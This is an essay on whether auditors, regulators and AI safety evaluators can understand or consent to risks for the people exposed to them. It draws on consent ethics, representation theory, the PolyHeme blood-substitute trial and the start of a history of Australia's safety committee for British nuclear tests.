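# Can auditors, regulators and safety institutes understand a risk on behalf of the people exposed to it?

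## What informed consent requires and what an intermediary could supply

Informed consent is permission that a competent person freely gives to something that affects them, based on an adequate understanding of what it involves. Doctors need it before most operations, and researchers need it before enrolling someone in a trial. The requirement is hard to meet when the people exposed to a risk aren't allowed to see the evidence about it. Governments classify military and intelligence records, companies guard commercial secrets, and some technical facts would help an attacker if published. A common answer is to have an independent body examine the evidence and report back. Doctors, nuclear officials and legislators had to consider long before AI companies did whether such a body can supply the understanding that everyone else lacks, or even consent on their behalf.

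A recent example is *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an October announcement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. "We can't publicly share all the information relevant to our safety work," the company wrote, because some of it could be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. A team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has begun to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic's stated aim is for evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Even if they do, a person whom those systems might harm will know only what the evaluators can publish.

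Every arrangement of this kind involves three parties. The *exposed people* would bear the harm if it occurred. The *risk-imposer* is the company, government or researcher whose activity creates the risk. The *intermediary* judges or reports on evidence that the exposed people cannot see.

### The parts of informed consent

Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish two senses of informed consent in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*. In the first, a patient or research subject autonomously authorizes an intervention. In the second, informed consent is whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital or a government. A patient who signs a form without understanding it has consented only in the second sense. Likewise, a panel of experts can follow every procedure for approving a risk without any exposed person having authorized it.

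Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent* lists the seven elements into which Beauchamp and Childress divided informed consent: competence, voluntariness, disclosure, a recommendation, understanding, a decision and an authorization. When evidence is secret, the most important are disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and a decision that could have gone the other way.

Secrecy prevents disclosure altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three legal standards for how much a doctor must disclose: what professionals in the field customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, or what this particular patient would find pertinent given her own values. American, English and Welsh courts have moved away from the professional standard. Classified programmes show the flaw in that standard. If a profession customarily tells outsiders nothing,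 someone imposing a risk could comply by staying silent. Under either patient-centred standard, a family living downwind of a weapons test would have a claim to hear about the expected fallout.

Most bioethicists would let a doctor keep quiet about a side effect if mentioning it would cause it. That silence is for the patient's own sake. Secrecy about a reactor, a wiretap or an AI model at least partly protects someone else, although it also protects the exposed people when the withheld material would help an attacker. Ignorance alone does not invalidate consent, since a volunteer can validly agree to take a drug so new that nobody knows its side effects. The problem arises when the risk-imposer knows something important that the exposed person cannot find out.

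Publishing every document would not guarantee that people understood the risk either. Many participants in clinical trials misread statistical risks or don't realize that they may receive a placebo, and they tend to overrate the benefits of taking part, even after an explanation in plain language. So an intermediary might still help.

Philosophers also dispute how much understanding valid consent requires. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that disclosure and understanding are separate requirements, so consent can be valid even if the person has not understood everything the other side ought to disclose. They begin with the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, where in 1963 researchers injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the cells were. The concealment was wrong regardless of how much of a full explanation the patients would have understood. *Understanding,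 Communication, and Consent* limits the necessary understanding to three things, including what the person is authorizing. If this is right, exposed people can consent without understanding the physics or the computer science. But the duty to disclose still stands and secrecy breaches it, so the argument helps the case for intermediaries less than it may seem to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws an argument from Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill that leaves more room for intermediaries. On this argument, trust and the deterrence of abuse require only that people have ready access to the information in case they come to suspect abuse, not that they hear or understand every risk. Exposed people cannot have that access when the evidence is secret, but an intermediary could have it on their behalf.

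Consent can formally remain voluntary when a risk is secret, since nobody threatens the exposed people, but they may have no offer to decline. A trial volunteer can turn down the offer to take part, whereas a town near a waste repository may never receive one. In medicine, a single patient with no expertise can veto the plans of many experts, and can withdraw consent after giving it. The patient's refusal usually binds the doctor even when it rests on a misunderstanding, while uninformed consent does not have the same force. If the same holds for secret risks, people who know only that some risk exists know enough to refuse it but not enough to accept it. People who don't know that the risk exists can neither accept nor refuse it.

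### Consent when a risk falls on many people

Even with complete openness, nobody can obtain actual consent from very large numbers of people. In *Risk and Consent*, the philosopher Douglas MacLean (1982) considered centralized decisions, in which one authority settles a risk for a whole population. He thought the consent of the people affected was the most promising way to justify such decisions, and doubted that justice, rights or efficiency would help much in working out how safe is safe enough. But if every person had a veto, one refusal among millions would stop a dam or a power station.

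MacLean therefore turned to other kinds of consent and to what a reasonable person would agree to. He described three models, each better able to justify a centralized decision but more controversial than the one before.

Bioethicists discuss several substitutes for actual consent, which suggest why the substitutes that could justify more are also more controversial. Tacit consent still requires a person to do something, as when a patient who sees the needle holds out an arm for a blood draw. Its reach is limited, since staying in one's own home near a test site hardly shows agreement to the tests. Presumed consent treats silence as agreement, as when a state takes organs from the dead unless they had opted out, and it is plausible only where people can opt out easily. Hypothetical consent rests on what people would agree to under suitable conditions. It can cover an entire population at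 once, including people who have never heard of the risk, even though none of them has actually agreed.

Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* defends a role for hypothetical consent by splitting autonomy into two concerns. Sovereignty is having the last word over some part of one's life. Nonalienation is, roughly, a fit between what happens to a person and that person's deep commitments. Doctors who treat an unconscious patient according to her known values serve nonalienation, but they cannot give her the last word. An intermediary that has seen secret evidence is in a similar position. It can estimate what the exposed people would accept if they saw the evidence, and the estimate may be worth having, but it does not give them the last word.

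Contractualists, who hold that a policy must be justifiable to each person affected and not merely beneficial in total, have tried to turn such reasoning into a rule for regulators. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, proposes that regulators allow a risky but useful activity only when nobody's prospects are worse with it than without it. Suppose a plant brings an expected gain of 10 units to each of 900 people and an expected loss of 20 units to each of the 100 who live beside it. The net expected gain is 7,000 units, so a regulator using cost-benefit analysis would approve the plant. Under Morgan-Knapp's rule, the regulator would refuse until the neighbours no longer faced an expected loss. The owners could meet this condition by adopting strict safety standards or by redirecting some of the gains, here at least 20 units to each neighbour. Endörfer, in the *Journal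 of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, likewise expects compensation for harm to matter a great deal in any workable compromise between banning beneficial risks and allowing them without conditions.

Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk as it looks before the outcome or after it. If a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, the risk is trivial for each of them beforehand, but it will probably kill someone, and that person will have a grave complaint. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends judging from afterwards as a viable option, but concedes that this seems to forbid a range of valuable activities that most people find permissible.

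Judging a risk by what is known beforehand is harder when some of the evidence is secret. On public information, a weapons test may seem to spread a tiny risk evenly over a whole region, while officials who hold the wind forecasts know which settlements the fallout is likely to reach. People with different information then reach different answers using the same rule. An intermediary with access to the forecasts could apply the rule properly and show that the risk is justifiable to the people downwind, but those people would still not have agreed to it.

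Consent may be too much to require. Governments change speed limits without getting every driver's consent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the need for robust consent as a matter of degree. The need grows with the danger, how controversial the intervention is, and the practitioner's conflicts of interest and lack of supervision. On this view, a good intermediary could reduce the need for consent by supervising whoever imposes the risk. This is a reasonable argument for intermediaries, and may be the best one available in some of the later examples, but it doesn't show that the people exposed to the risk consented.

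A majority vote does not settle the matter either. Grill, in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, asks when a group can count as consenting although some members refuse, and distinguishes this from democratic decision-making, which needs a separate justification. If any large enough share of members could consent for the group, people whom a policy barely affects could outvote those it restricts, supposedly for their own good. Grill therefore tries a rule that counts only those who consent out of self-interest and requires them to make up 70 percent of the group. In one example, a community of 24 considers a gambling ban. Twenty addicted gamblers want it for themselves, two people who hardly gamble want it for the others' sake, and two keen gamblers object. The group consents, because 83 percent of its members support the ban out of self-interest. If five more people who hardly gamble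 move in and support the ban for the others' sake, that share drops to 69 percent and the group no longer consents, although nobody new has objected. Grill concludes that any acceptable rule must weigh people's motives and what they stand to gain or lose. The same problem arises when a nation approves a hazard in one remote district, since most of the approval comes from people who will never live near it.

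### Understanding, deciding and warning

Someone who wants to buy an old house hires a surveyor. The surveyor crawls under the floor, recognises dry rot and writes a report. The surveyor understands the condition of the timber on the buyer's behalf, but the buyer still decides whether to buy.

Deciding for someone else takes authority as well as expertise. A relative may have that authority for an unconscious patient. Consent that one person or body gives on behalf of another is called *proxy consent*. A neighbour who sees that a roof is on fire can warn the people inside without authority or expertise, as long as the neighbour is free to speak.

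Someone who understands a danger can usually warn others about it, but secrecy can separate understanding from warning. An intermediary bound to confidentiality may understand everything and be unable to warn anyone, or may warn in terms too general to act on. A committee may also have the power to decide while understanding very little. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), outside evaluators are responsible for understanding the risks and for some of the warning, since they can report incidents and inform the public. Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of the models, and the arrangement does not make the evaluators anyone's proxy.

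Exposed people might also agree, without seeing the evidence, to let a named intermediary judge the risk under terms they know. This is *consent to the arrangement*. They have to understand who will judge the risk, what access the intermediary will have, how freely it can speak and what power it has to intervene. Hardly any of that needs to be secret, so secrecy about the risk does not rule out this kind of consent.

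Medicine offers a partial precedent, since some patients ask for no details and leave key decisions to the medical team. Bioethicists usually object to patients agreeing in advance to whatever the doctor thinks best, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds delegation fairly easy to reconcile with autonomy when the patient can take the decision back on request. Some rights, perhaps including the right to leave a clinical trial, may not be open to waiver at all. By analogy, consent to an intermediary should cover a risk of roughly known kind and size, and people should be able to withdraw that consent. Millions of people cannot individually consent to an intermediary any more than they can to a risk, but they can debate the terms in public and vote on them, which they cannot do with classified data.

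### What makes an intermediary a representative

An intermediary can act for exposed people only if some relation ties it to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* defines representation as making citizens' voices, opinions and perspectives present in public policy making, and adds that the concept includes conflicting standards for representatives. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin examined several of these standards in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The authorization view defines a representative as someone the represented have empowered in advance to act for them, while the accountability view defines a representative as someone who must answer to them afterwards. Pitkin thought both views too formal because they cover how a representative gains or loses the position but not the conduct in between. On her account, a representative must act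 in the interest of the represented and in a way that responds to them.

*Political Representation*, an essay in the French journal *Raisons politiques*, takes the same substantive view and adds that a representative should never be an independent expert. This is a problem for auditors and evaluators, whose usefulness depends on being independent experts. An evaluator can be honest, skilled and free of the company's influence, and still have no tie to the people at risk.

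The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes responsive from indicative representatives in "Representation, Responsive and Indicative" (2010). A responsive representative follows the instructions or wishes of the people represented and changes course when they do. An indicative representative resembles them, as a randomly chosen jury resembles the public, so its conclusion is evidence of what they would have concluded. When the evidence about a risk is secret, the people exposed can give at most general instructions, such as a ceiling on the acceptable chance of an accident. A panel of ordinary residents with security clearance needs no instructions, and its verdict would be some indication of what their neighbours would accept. Such a panel would probably need experts to explain the evidence, whereas a team of specialists may understand it very well but hardly resemble the exposed population.

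### The argument under test

The case for consenting through an intermediary goes as follows.

1. Exposed people consent to a serious risk only if they understand it.
2. The risk-imposer cannot publish the evidence that they would need in order to understand it.
3. A trustworthy intermediary sees the evidence and understands it.
4. What the intermediary understands and decides can count as the exposed people's own understanding and decision.
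5. Therefore the exposed people can consent to the risk through the intermediary.

People who make this argument in conversation tend to skip step 4, but the conclusion does not follow without it. However well a stranger understands a danger, that understanding does not contribute to anyone else's consent unless the stranger has some standing to act for them. Step 4 also combines understanding a risk with deciding whether to accept it. Even if understanding can pass from one party to another, the decision has to come from someone who is able to refuse. The most plausible way to make step 4 true is for the exposed people to consent to the arrangement, because the intermediary's standing then comes from them.

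Whether step 3 holds is mostly a question of fact. It fails if the intermediary sees too little, or if it suffers *capture*, meaning that it comes to serve the body it checks. This can happen because that body pays it, selects it or supplies the information it depends on, because it hopes for future access, or because the two share an outlook.

| Case | Step it mainly tests | The point at issue |
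|---|---|---|
| The PolyHeme blood-substitute trial | 4 | Deciding for patients who cannot speak for themselves |
| Australia's safety committee for the British nuclear tests | 3 | Whether the committee deserved trust |
| New Mexico's evaluators of a nuclear waste repository | 3 | Whether the exposed side can have experts of its own |
| Congress and the secret collection of telephone records | 4 | Representatives who know and may not tell |
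| Pollution auditors in Gujarat | 3 | Who pays the auditor |
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | 3 | What an outsider can see and confirm |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | 4 | How much of a judgment reaches the public |
| The UK AI Security Institute and audit laws | 4 | Whether public authority supplies standing and power |
| Google's double-blind test | 2 and 3 | Checking claims while secrets stay secret |

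Five questions help assess a given arrangement. The house buyer does well on all of them, but there is an obvious way to fail each one.

- **Who appointed the intermediary?** The buyer chose the surveyor. If the seller had chosen, the same report would be worth less, and the surveyor would have a weaker claim to be acting for the buyer.
- **What could it see?** A surveyor who finds the cellar locked can report only on the rest of the house. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should have access to.
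- **What could it check?** An intermediary needs to establish *correctness*, whether what it was shown is true, and *completeness*, whether it was shown everything that matters. Completeness is usually harder, since a missing document leaves no gap on the page.
- **What could it say?** The risk-imposer often has a right of *redaction*, the removal of material from a report before publication. Exposed people can then find it hard to tell a clean report from a trimmed one.
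- **What could it stop?** The buyer can walk away from the sale. An intermediary with no power to halt the activity, acting for people who have none either, can tell them about the rot, but they will be living in the house regardless.

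## Proxy consent in medicine and the PolyHeme trial

When a stroke or an accident leaves an adult unable to decide about treatment, doctors ask a surrogate, usually a relative, to decide. Some patients name a surrogate in advance. If a patient hasn't, most American states use a fixed ranking of relatives to determine who decides, as Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) explain in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* A surrogate's authority therefore comes from the patient or the law, and neither the hospital nor a drug company chooses the surrogate.

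Surrogates can decide by *substituted judgment*, choosing what the patient would have chosen, or by *best interests*, choosing whatever would do the patient most good. Best interests is the usual fallback when nobody knows what the patient wanted. American surrogates are supposed to use substituted judgment, but many don't. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites earlier research in which 78 percent of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. Of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five had no use for a tool that predicts what patients want, because they had decided by best interests.

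Researchers measure surrogates' accuracy with hypothetical cases because comatose patients can't say what they want. For example, a patient says whether she would want doctors to restart her heart after months in a coma, and her surrogate separately predicts her answer. In 2006 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted correctly about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing preferences beforehand didn't improve accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, gives a similar median of 71 percent, but it includes studies in which earlier conversations did improve accuracy.

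Such percentages overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes when nearly all patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about hypothetical strokes. Surrogates were 96 percent accurate on whether the patient would prefer a clot-dissolving drug to no treatment, because almost every patient preferred the drug. They agreed with the patient 74 percent of the time about joining a standard randomized trial, but they identified only nine of the 43 patients who would have joined. Of the 27 surrogates who would have enrolled the patient, 18 would have done so against the patient's wishes.

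Relatives aren't clearly better than statistics at predicting what a patient would want. Shalowitz and colleagues used opinion surveys to build a crude rule, which predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and surrogates 78.4 percent. If accuracy were the only reason to ask relatives, a formula could replace them. Doctors still ask them partly out of respect for their place in the patient's life.

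The surrogate model fits secret risks poorly. A surrogate decides for a patient who has lost the capacity to decide, and the doctor can tell the surrogate everything. People living near a nuclear waste repository are competent adults who lack information, so the obvious remedy is to inform them. A surrogate also decides for one person, whom she usually knows well, rather than for a whole district whose residents disagree.

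Emergency research falls between these two situations. The patient is unconscious when treatment starts, but a week earlier they were a competent adult who could have heard about the trial.

### Emergency trials without consent

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a "narrow exception" to informed consent in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996). Section 50.24 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, sets out the conditions. Patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which the available treatments are "unproven or unsatisfactory". They must be unable to consent, there must be no time to get consent from a legally authorized representative, and researchers must have no reasonable way to identify likely patients beforehand. The trial must offer patients a prospect of direct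 benefit, at a reasonable risk.

An institutional review board, which approves research on people at a hospital or university, decides whether a trial meets these conditions, and a doctor who has no part in the trial must agree. The researchers must consult representatives of the communities the patients will come from and, before starting, disclose the plan, its risks and its expected benefits to those communities. They must also set up an independent committee to monitor the results and, where feasible, try to find a member of each patient's family who could object before treatment begins.

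Consultation doesn't give the community a veto. The rule requires no vote, and each review board decides for itself whether the consultation was good enough. This makes disclosure more important, because it is the only protection that gives future patients some of the information a consenting volunteer would receive.

The FDA can also refuse an application. Its senior bioethicist, Sara Goldkind, said at a workshop the FDA held with other health agencies, *Safety of Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers (HBOCs)* (2008), that the FDA had received more than 60 applications since 1996 and only about a third had gone ahead. One of the trials that went ahead tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute.

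### PolyHeme and the surgical trial

Northfield Laboratories, of Evanston, Illinois, made PolyHeme from outdated donor blood. The company burst the red cells, extracted the hemoglobin, which carries oxygen, and chemically linked the molecules. PolyHeme was compatible with every blood type and kept for a year or more, while donated blood lasts about 42 days. Ambulances and army medics could have carried it where they couldn't carry blood. Hemoglobin outside red cells can narrow blood vessels and cause clots, but Northfield said that linking the molecules removed the toxicity.

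Between 1998 and 2000 the company tested PolyHeme on patients having surgery for a bulging aorta, all of whom had given informed consent. Surgeons drew off some of each patient's blood beforehand, replaced it with other fluids and returned the blood later. They hoped that PolyHeme would let them draw off more and avoid using donated blood. Northfield Laboratories (2006) eventually published a summary of the results. Ten of the 81 patients who received PolyHeme had heart attacks, two of them fatal, while none of the 71 patients in the comparison group had one. Eight patients died in the PolyHeme group and four in the comparison group. Serious adverse events affected 54 percent of PolyHeme patients and 28 percent of the comparison group. PolyHeme patients were no more likely to avoid donated blood.

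Northfield attributed the heart attacks to problems managing the patients' fluids. The surgeons had removed 2.8 litres of blood in the PolyHeme group, compared with 1.5 litres in the other group, and had put correspondingly more fluid back. Nine of the ten heart-attack patients had signs consistent with fluid overload. Only one of the 35 PolyHeme patients at the two busiest hospitals had a heart attack, compared with nine of the 46 elsewhere, which suggests the way hospitals handled patients made a difference.

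That explanation is plausible, but Northfield conceded that the trial could not separate the effect of PolyHeme from the effect of the extra fluid. Evidence from similar products also counted against the explanation. In 1998 Baxter stopped a trauma trial of its own blood substitute after 24 of 52 treated patients died, compared with eight of 46 who had standard care. In *Despite Heart Attack Deaths, PolyHeme Still Being Tested On Trauma Patients* (Burton, 2006), William Hoffman, an intensive-care doctor and former medical director at a rival company, said that heart attacks and strokes were associated with hemoglobin-based substitutes as a class. He called it "self-serving and potentially misleading" to blame something other than the product. Whichever explanation was right, a reasonable patient would have wanted to hear about the ten heart attacks before agreeing to take PolyHeme.

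### Who knew about the heart attacks

In March 2003 the FDA authorized Northfield to test PolyHeme on trauma patients under the emergency rule, and enrolment began that December. The patients were bleeding so heavily that their blood pressure had collapsed. Half received PolyHeme from the ambulance onwards, for up to 12 hours or six units. The other half received salt solution in the ambulance and donated blood in hospital. Until 2006, some people knew much more about the earlier trial than others.

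| Who | What they knew about the surgical trial | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield | Everything | Publish the results or drop the new trial |
| The FDA | The results, as Northfield reported them | Refuse or halt the new trial |
| Doctors in the surgical trial | What happened to their own patients | Press Northfield to publish |
| Doctors in the trauma trial | The heart attacks, in confidence, with Northfield's explanation | Decline to take part |
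| Hospital review boards | Northfield's summary of its earlier studies | Refuse approval at their own hospital |
| Local residents | What hospitals chose to tell them | Attend a meeting or ask for an opt-out wristband |

The doctors who had run the surgical trial could not assemble its results themselves. Ronald Fairman, a surgeon at the University of Pennsylvania, told Burton that he had repeatedly urged Northfield to write up the data, without success. The company denied resisting publication and said it had not put resources into the work.

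The FDA knew about the excess deaths and let the trial proceed. Jay Epstein, who ran its blood-products office, called the deaths alarming but the side effects "not a show-stopper". He accepted fluid overload as the likely cause. The FDA's judgment may have been defensible, but outsiders could not examine the evidence behind it.

Local review boards were closer to the patients but had less information. According to a Northfield Laboratories (2006) statement defending the trial, 32 boards reviewed the protocol and a brochure summarizing all the earlier studies. Northfield, which had the most to gain from approval, had written the brochure. The hospitals also received money for taking part, typically about $10,000 a patient, although they said it only covered the cost of collecting data. Approval was not automatic, since American Medical News (2004) reported that 16 boards had approved the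 trial by November 2004 and two had not.

Residents learned least, even though the rule required that they be told about the risks. Lehigh Valley Hospital in Pennsylvania told its community that PolyHeme had "not caused organ damage" in past studies. Brooke Army Medical Center in Texas said it had shown "no clinically relevant adverse effects" in trials so far. A surgeon at the University of Kentucky said doctors were limited in what they could tell the public because "everything in the study is confidential". In 2005, after an outside consultant complained, the FDA had Northfield mention serious cardiovascular problems on its website. Five of the hospitals then mentioned them too, well after many trauma patients had been treated.

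Few people came to the meetings. Grassley (2006), a letter from Senator Charles Grassley to the FDA, cites a report that sessions at Loyola University's hospital in Chicago drew between zero and five people. Researchers in Oregon suspended their participation because sparse attendance had prevented local approval. Elsewhere, anyone who wanted to refuse had to ask for a light-blue wristband reading "I decline the Northfield PolyHeme Study" and wear it in case of an accident. The trial presumed consent without giving people an easy way to opt out. Residents who had heard only that PolyHeme was safe also had little reason to want the wristband.

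Patients had a right to withdraw later, but by then most of the exposure had already happened. Staff were to try to reach a legal representative or relative every half hour at first, then hourly until 12 hours after the injury. A patient who woke the next day could leave the study, but only after the PolyHeme treatment had ended.

The results became public in February 2006, when Burton described them in the *Wall Street Journal* using internal company documents. Northfield confirmed the heart attacks. According to BioCentury's *Northfield off on WSJ report* (2006), the company said that the full data had gone to the FDA and disputed that it had discouraged publication. Northfield released its own detailed summary in March.

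The Senate Finance Committee (2006), which Grassley chaired, then obtained correspondence with the FDA showing that a second federal office had been objecting for nearly two years. The Office for Human Research Protections, which advises the US health department on the treatment of research subjects, mainly saw no basis for giving patients PolyHeme without consent once they reached the hospital. Hospitals had donated blood, which the office did not consider an "unproven or unsatisfactory" treatment. Northfield replied that early transfusions can themselves harm trauma patients and that PolyHeme might prove better.

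The research-protection office first wrote to the FDA in June 2004 and took its concerns to the acting commissioner that November. But the FDA had asserted sole jurisdiction over the trial, so the office could only keep asking for a joint review. Its officials told Senate staff that they would never have approved the study. As an intermediary, the office had relevant expertise and no apparent stake in PolyHeme, but it could not stop the trial or, in practice, alert the people who might end up in it. Four of the 31 participating institutions had suspended recruitment by 10 March 2006, according to Grassley, but some soon resumed and the trial ran to completion.

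### The trauma trial's results

Steven Gould, Northfield's chief executive, presented the final figures at the FDA's 2008 workshop. Within 30 days, 47 of the 350 patients in the PolyHeme group had died (13.4 percent), compared with 35 of the 364 who had standard care (9.6 percent). The death rate was about 40 percent higher with PolyHeme, although chance could explain a difference of that size in a trial this small. Northfield had aimed to show that PolyHeme was better than standard care or, failing that, worse by no more than an agreed margin. The full results showed neither, though they missed the second aim only narrowly.

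Gould put more weight on an analysis that left out 124 patients whose enrolment or treatment had seriously departed from the protocol. Among the remaining 590, the death rate was 11.1 percent in the PolyHeme group and 9.3 percent in the other, a difference within the margin. He said international guidance favours this method for such trials. However, the excluded patients accounted for 16 deaths in the PolyHeme group and only six in the other. Gould pointed out that PolyHeme patients had worse blood clotting before treatment, which predicts death after an injury, so chance may explain part of the gap. But excluding patients after random assignment can undo the balance that randomization is meant to create, so the full count is the safer guide to harm.

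Moore, Moore and colleagues (2009), who included Gould, published the results in *Human Polymerized Hemoglobin for the Treatment of Hemorrhagic Shock*. They concluded that PolyHeme's benefits outweighed its risks when a patient needs blood and none is available. The trial barely tested that situation, because all the hospitals were in cities and the median journey to them took 26 minutes.

The evidence on heart attacks was also mixed. The treating doctors reported heart attacks in 11 patients who received PolyHeme and three who did not. A committee of experts then reviewed every patient's records without knowing who had received PolyHeme, and found no discernible difference between the groups. But its criteria were so broad that just over half the patients in each group showed some evidence of a heart attack, so its finding is weak reassurance about the cases the doctors reported.

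### Would the pooled evidence have shown the danger earlier?

Northfield was one of several companies testing hemoglobin-based blood substitutes, and each trial was too small to show whether the products were dangerous. In *Cell-free hemoglobin-based blood substitutes and risk of myocardial infarction and death* (2008), published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Charles Natanson of the National Institutes of Health and colleagues combined 16 randomized trials of five products, with 3,711 patients. They found some of the results, which had never appeared in a journal, in press releases and an FDA review. Public Citizen, a consumer group whose doctors co-wrote the paper, had sued the FDA for data.

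In the combined trials, 164 patients given a substitute died, compared with 123 of the other patients. The relative risk of death, which is the rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group, was 1.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.05 to 1.61. There were 59 heart attacks in the treated group and 16 in the comparison group, for a relative risk of 2.71 (1.67 to 4.40). The evidence of increased risk was much stronger for heart attacks than for deaths, where the interval only narrowly excludes no effect.

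Natanson and colleagues also argued that anyone who could see all the data could have recognized the danger years earlier. By 2000, according to Public Citizen's *Study Finds New Blood Substitutes Increase Risk of Death, Heart Attacks* (2008), trials of four products already showed a 27 percent higher risk of death and a 177 percent higher risk of heart attack. If the FDA had halted trials then, the researchers wrote, it would most likely have prevented deaths and heart attacks in later trials. Natanson told *Cardiology Today* (Adams 2008) that review boards needed access to earlier results to protect the public. A board considering PolyHeme could read Northfield's brochure but had no comparable access to unpublished results from Northfield's competitors.

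Biopure, which made another of the products, rejected the analysis. Its vice-president told the *Washington Post* that the products and patients differed too much for the results to be pooled (Stein, 2008, *FDA Faulted for Approving Studies of Artificial Blood*). Natanson and colleagues had tested for this and found no sign that the effect varied between trials, though such tests easily miss real differences when events are few. Sangart, a third manufacturer, complained that the analysis had counted 46 treated patients in one of its trials instead of 59. The correction hardly affects the total, because the trial had two deaths either way.

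Epstein replied that the FDA had been "independently" aware of essentially the same concerns, had weighed each product separately and had blocked some studies. Jesse Goodman, who headed the FDA's biologics centre, added that critics had attacked the agency both for being too restrictive and for being too lax. He stressed the need for something to give bleeding patients whom doctors can't transfuse. The day after the *JAMA* paper appeared online, an FDA reviewer, Toby Silverman, presented the agency's own tally of published data. It showed more heart attacks with five companies' products and more deaths with four of them, though she warned that it was not a meta-analysis and that some of the trials had no comparison group.

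The case that these products shared a risk of heart attack is strong. It is less clear whether the FDA should have stopped every trial in 2000, because a general halt would also have stopped any product that turned out to be safer. Either way, the FDA had access to the evidence and was in a better position than anyone else to combine the companies' results, but it chose to judge the products one at a time. Outside researchers who wanted to combine the results could not get all the data, so for years nobody outside the agency could test whether that choice was right.

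### Data monitoring committees

The independent data monitoring committee that the emergency rule requires is a more encouraging model. It is a small group of outside specialists who examine a trial's results while the trial is still running. Patients and their doctors normally don't see those results, because early figures swing widely and might lead patients to drop out or doctors to change their treatment before the trial could give a reliable answer. The committee compares the groups at set points and can recommend stopping the trial if one group is doing much worse. Sangart's committee for two hip surgery trials, for instance, had two anaesthetists and a cardiologist, whom the company included because of the heart problems with earlier products. It met when a third of the patients had enrolled and again at two thirds.

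Knowingly joining a trial is probably the best existing example of consent to having others assess a risk on one's behalf. A volunteer can learn in advance that a committee will see evidence she can't, when it will look, and what would lead it to intervene. She knows roughly what kind of risk she is accepting, and she can leave whenever she likes. The evidence is kept secret to make the results reliable, and the secrecy is temporary, at least if the sponsor publishes the results when the trial ends.

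Even then, the arrangement has weaknesses. The company running the trial usually appoints the committee and receives its advice. The members rely on what the trial's doctors record, and their job is to judge whether this trial should continue, which doesn't include checking whether patients were told the truth about earlier trials.

In the PolyHeme trauma trial, the committee reviewed deaths and adverse events four times, covering the first 500 patients. It found no statistically significant trend that would justify a change and advised Northfield to continue. That advice looks reasonable in hindsight, since the difference in deaths was not significant even in the complete results. But the patients had never agreed to rely on the committee, and so few people attended the public meetings that hardly any patients can have known it existed.

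The surgical trial had a monitoring committee too, and its patients had consented to take part. At its first scheduled review, the committee noticed differences between the two groups and asked for an analysis that showed who had received PolyHeme. That analysis revealed the heart attacks after 138 patients had enrolled, and the trial closed with 152 enrolled. The findings went to Northfield and the FDA. By the time the public could read them, about 600 trauma patients had entered the next trial.

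## Australia's safety committee for the British nuclear tests

Britain exploded twelve nuclear weapons in Australia between 1952 and 1957, some on the Monte Bello Islands off the west coast and the rest at Emu and Maralinga in the South Australian desert. British scientists kept the designs secret, partly because they hoped to resume nuclear cooperation with the United States and feared a leak would prevent it. For the first three explosions, the Australian government largely had to trust British assurances of safety. In 1955 it set up the Atomic Weapons Tests Safety Committee, a panel of scientists who would see some of the secret information and could veto a firing.

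Most of the evidence about the committee comes from a public inquiry held thirty years later, which collected British and Australian files and questioned surviving officials. *The Report of the Royal Commission into British Nuclear Tests in Australia* (McClelland, Fitch and Jonas, 1985) concluded that the prime minister, Robert Menzies, had originally agreed to the tests without consulting his cabinet and without any scientific knowledge of the hazards.

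### Who sat on the committee

The committee had to examine Britain's information about each proposed test, decide whether the safety measures would prevent injury to people and damage to livestock and property, and advise the prime minister. Nobody asked it to find out whether the people downwind accepted the risk. Its advice went through the Minister for Supply, Howard Beale, who was also an enthusiastic public advocate of the tests.

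Menzies wanted members the public would trust as "guardians of the public interest" and nobody could identify as "having an interest in the success of defence atomic experiments". He doubted that a committee of fewer than five could meet this standard, particularly if it included the Defence Scientific Adviser and the chief scientist of the Department of Supply, according to the letter quoted in Pearls and Irritations' *Qui custodiet ipsos custodes?* The committee had five members, including both men, and the adviser, Leslie Martin, became chairman. The others were the head of the government's X-ray and radium laboratory, the deputy chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and Ernest Titterton, a nuclear physicist at the Australian National University. The director of the weather bureau soon joined them.

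Titterton was the hardest to reconcile with Menzies's standard. According to Pearls and Irritations' *The Ticking Time Bombs of Nuclear Australia*, he was English and had stayed with the American atomic bomb project until 1947, longer than any other British scientist. He had also helped Britain's earlier tests in Australia succeed.

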